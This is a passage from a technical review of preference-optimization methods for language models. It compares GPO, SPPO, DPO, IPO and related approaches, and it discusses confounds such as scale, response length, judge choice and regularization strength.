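GPO leads SPPO by 2 to 4 points after one iteration, but SPPO is ahead after three iterations with both of the larger preference models, although Zhang and colleagues write that GPO consistently outperforms it. The difference in scale could produce this pattern even if neither target is better. Log-odds change at least four times as fast as win rates, so unless the step size compensates, GPO moves the policy further in each iteration and would both improve and overshoot sooner. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence from the starting model would separate the effect of scale from that of the target.

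Length is another confound. After three iterations, policies trained with the general preference model had higher raw win rates but lower length-controlled win rates than those trained with Bradley–Terry in all four comparisons. Results also depend on the judge. For the 8-billion-parameter general preference model, GPO and SPPO had raw win rates of 41.5% and 41.6% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and 67.5% and 63.4% with GPT-4o-mini. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations graded out of 10, the same GPO policy scored 7.54, below the starting model's 8.03.

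Zhang and colleagues also tried dividing the log-ratio in the GPO loss by the length of the response. After one iteration with the smaller general preference model, this version had a length-controlled win rate of 45.6%, compared with 55.7% for ordinary GPO, with GPT-4o-mini judging both. Its answers were no shorter than those from ordinary GPO. Dividing by length also changes how far the policy moves for a given target, so the normalized version would need its own step size.

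The preference model can matter about as much as the transform. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept SPPO, which uses win rates, and changed the model that supplies the preferences. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the policy won 40.9% with a 2-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model and 42.1% with the general model. The general model's advantage in predicting preferences also disappeared at 8 billion parameters, where it scored 70.08% on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark, and the Bradley–Terry model scored 70.10%.

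### General preference reinforcement learning

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, May 2026) extends the general preference model by treating each part of the log-odds as a separate reward instead of immediately adding the parts into one number. The policy generates a group of eight responses to each prompt. For each response, the method averages each part over the other responses in the group, subtracts the group mean and divides by the group's standard deviation before combining the parts. If one part starts to dominate, a controller changes the weights and strengthens the KL penalty.

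Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. The same kind of online training with a Bradley–Terry reward model reached 41.9%. The average length was 1,600, shorter than for any other method with a reward model in the comparison. (The papers label these lengths as tokens, but Umer and colleagues capped responses at 512 tokens in training, so the figures are probably characters.)

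| Version, with the 8B preference model | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, three parts | 56.5% | 1,600 |
| One part | 44.2% | 1,738 |
| One normalization shared by all parts | 52.3% | 2,104 |
| No controller | 52.8% | 1,742 |

None of these variations changes Ψ. The full method and the one-part version both work with log-odds, and most of the gain comes from separating the parts. The comparison with GPO is even less controlled, because the training algorithm changes too, and the SPPO and GPO results on AlpacaEval are identical to those Zhang and colleagues had published. The 17.5-point lead over GPO with the same size of preference model is therefore not evidence about whether log-odds work better than win rates.

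Dividing by the group's standard deviation reduces how much Ψ matters. With two responses and one reward, the better response gets +1 and the worse one −1 under every strictly increasing Ψ, whether the preference probability is 0.51 or 0.99. With eight responses, the shape of Ψ still affects their relative spacing, but its overall scale cancels on each prompt. The division therefore removes most of the difference between transforms that arises when the same τ applies to contested and settled prompts, as well as the information that raters care more about one prompt than another.

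### DPO against IPO

DPO and IPO differ in both Ψ and the loss, so a direct comparison cannot show which change caused a difference in results. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* describes the change in the transform, from an unbounded objective to a bounded one, and *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) describes the change in the loss.

In the noisy-label experiments described earlier, IPO did worse than DPO on the movie-review task of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, and about as well as DPO in the tests by Im and Li. Neither comparison matched the policies by KL divergence.

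Comparisons between DPO and IPO depend heavily on tuning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that DPO is highly sensitive to the regularization strength, especially when the quality of the preference pairs varies. Many papers, including *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025), write β for this parameter in both losses, but equal values do not mean equal regularization. At β = 0.1, IPO's target log-ratio gap is 5. At that gap, DPO's implied preference is only 0.62, and the gradient of its loss with respect to the gap is still 76% as large as at the start. Matching IPO to DPO at β = 0.1 near πref requires β = 0.025 for IPO, which raises its target to 20, where DPO's implied preference is 0.88.

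The learning rate also needs separate tuning for each loss. With β = 0.1 in both, the initial slope of the loss with respect to the gap is 10 for IPO and 0.05 for DPO. Adam removes most of this constant factor, but not the difference in how the two losses weight pairs during training.

Length normalization can also change the comparison. Standard DPO sums log-ratios over all tokens without dividing by length. If IPO does the same, a gap of 5 requires a change of about 2.5% per token on two 200-token responses, but about 28% on two 20-token responses. If an implementation averages over tokens instead, β = 0.1 requires a change by a factor of 148 per token, and restoring the original target for 200-token responses would take β = 20. A study that normalizes one loss but not the other, or uses the same β before and after normalization, therefore compares very different amounts of training.

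Changes unrelated to Ψ can easily affect results as much as the choice of transform does. In the AlpacaEval results of Umer and colleagues, DPO scores 40.3% and SimPO 44.7%, with nearly equal answer lengths. SimPO keeps DPO's logistic loss but normalizes by length, drops the reference policy and adds a margin.

Separating the effect of the transform from that of the loss would take four runs that use the same model of the preference probabilities. Two runs would use a squared loss to fit the log-ratio gap, one to logit(p)/τ and the other to 4(p − 1/2)/τ. The factor of 4 gives both targets the same slope at p = 1/2. The other two would use a logistic loss, one with p as the soft label and the other with σ(4(p − 1/2)), which turns 0.99 into 0.88. Comparing runs with the same loss would measure the effect of Ψ, and comparing runs with the same target would measure the effect of the loss. SPPO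 and GPO come close to the two squared-loss runs, but their scales are not matched.
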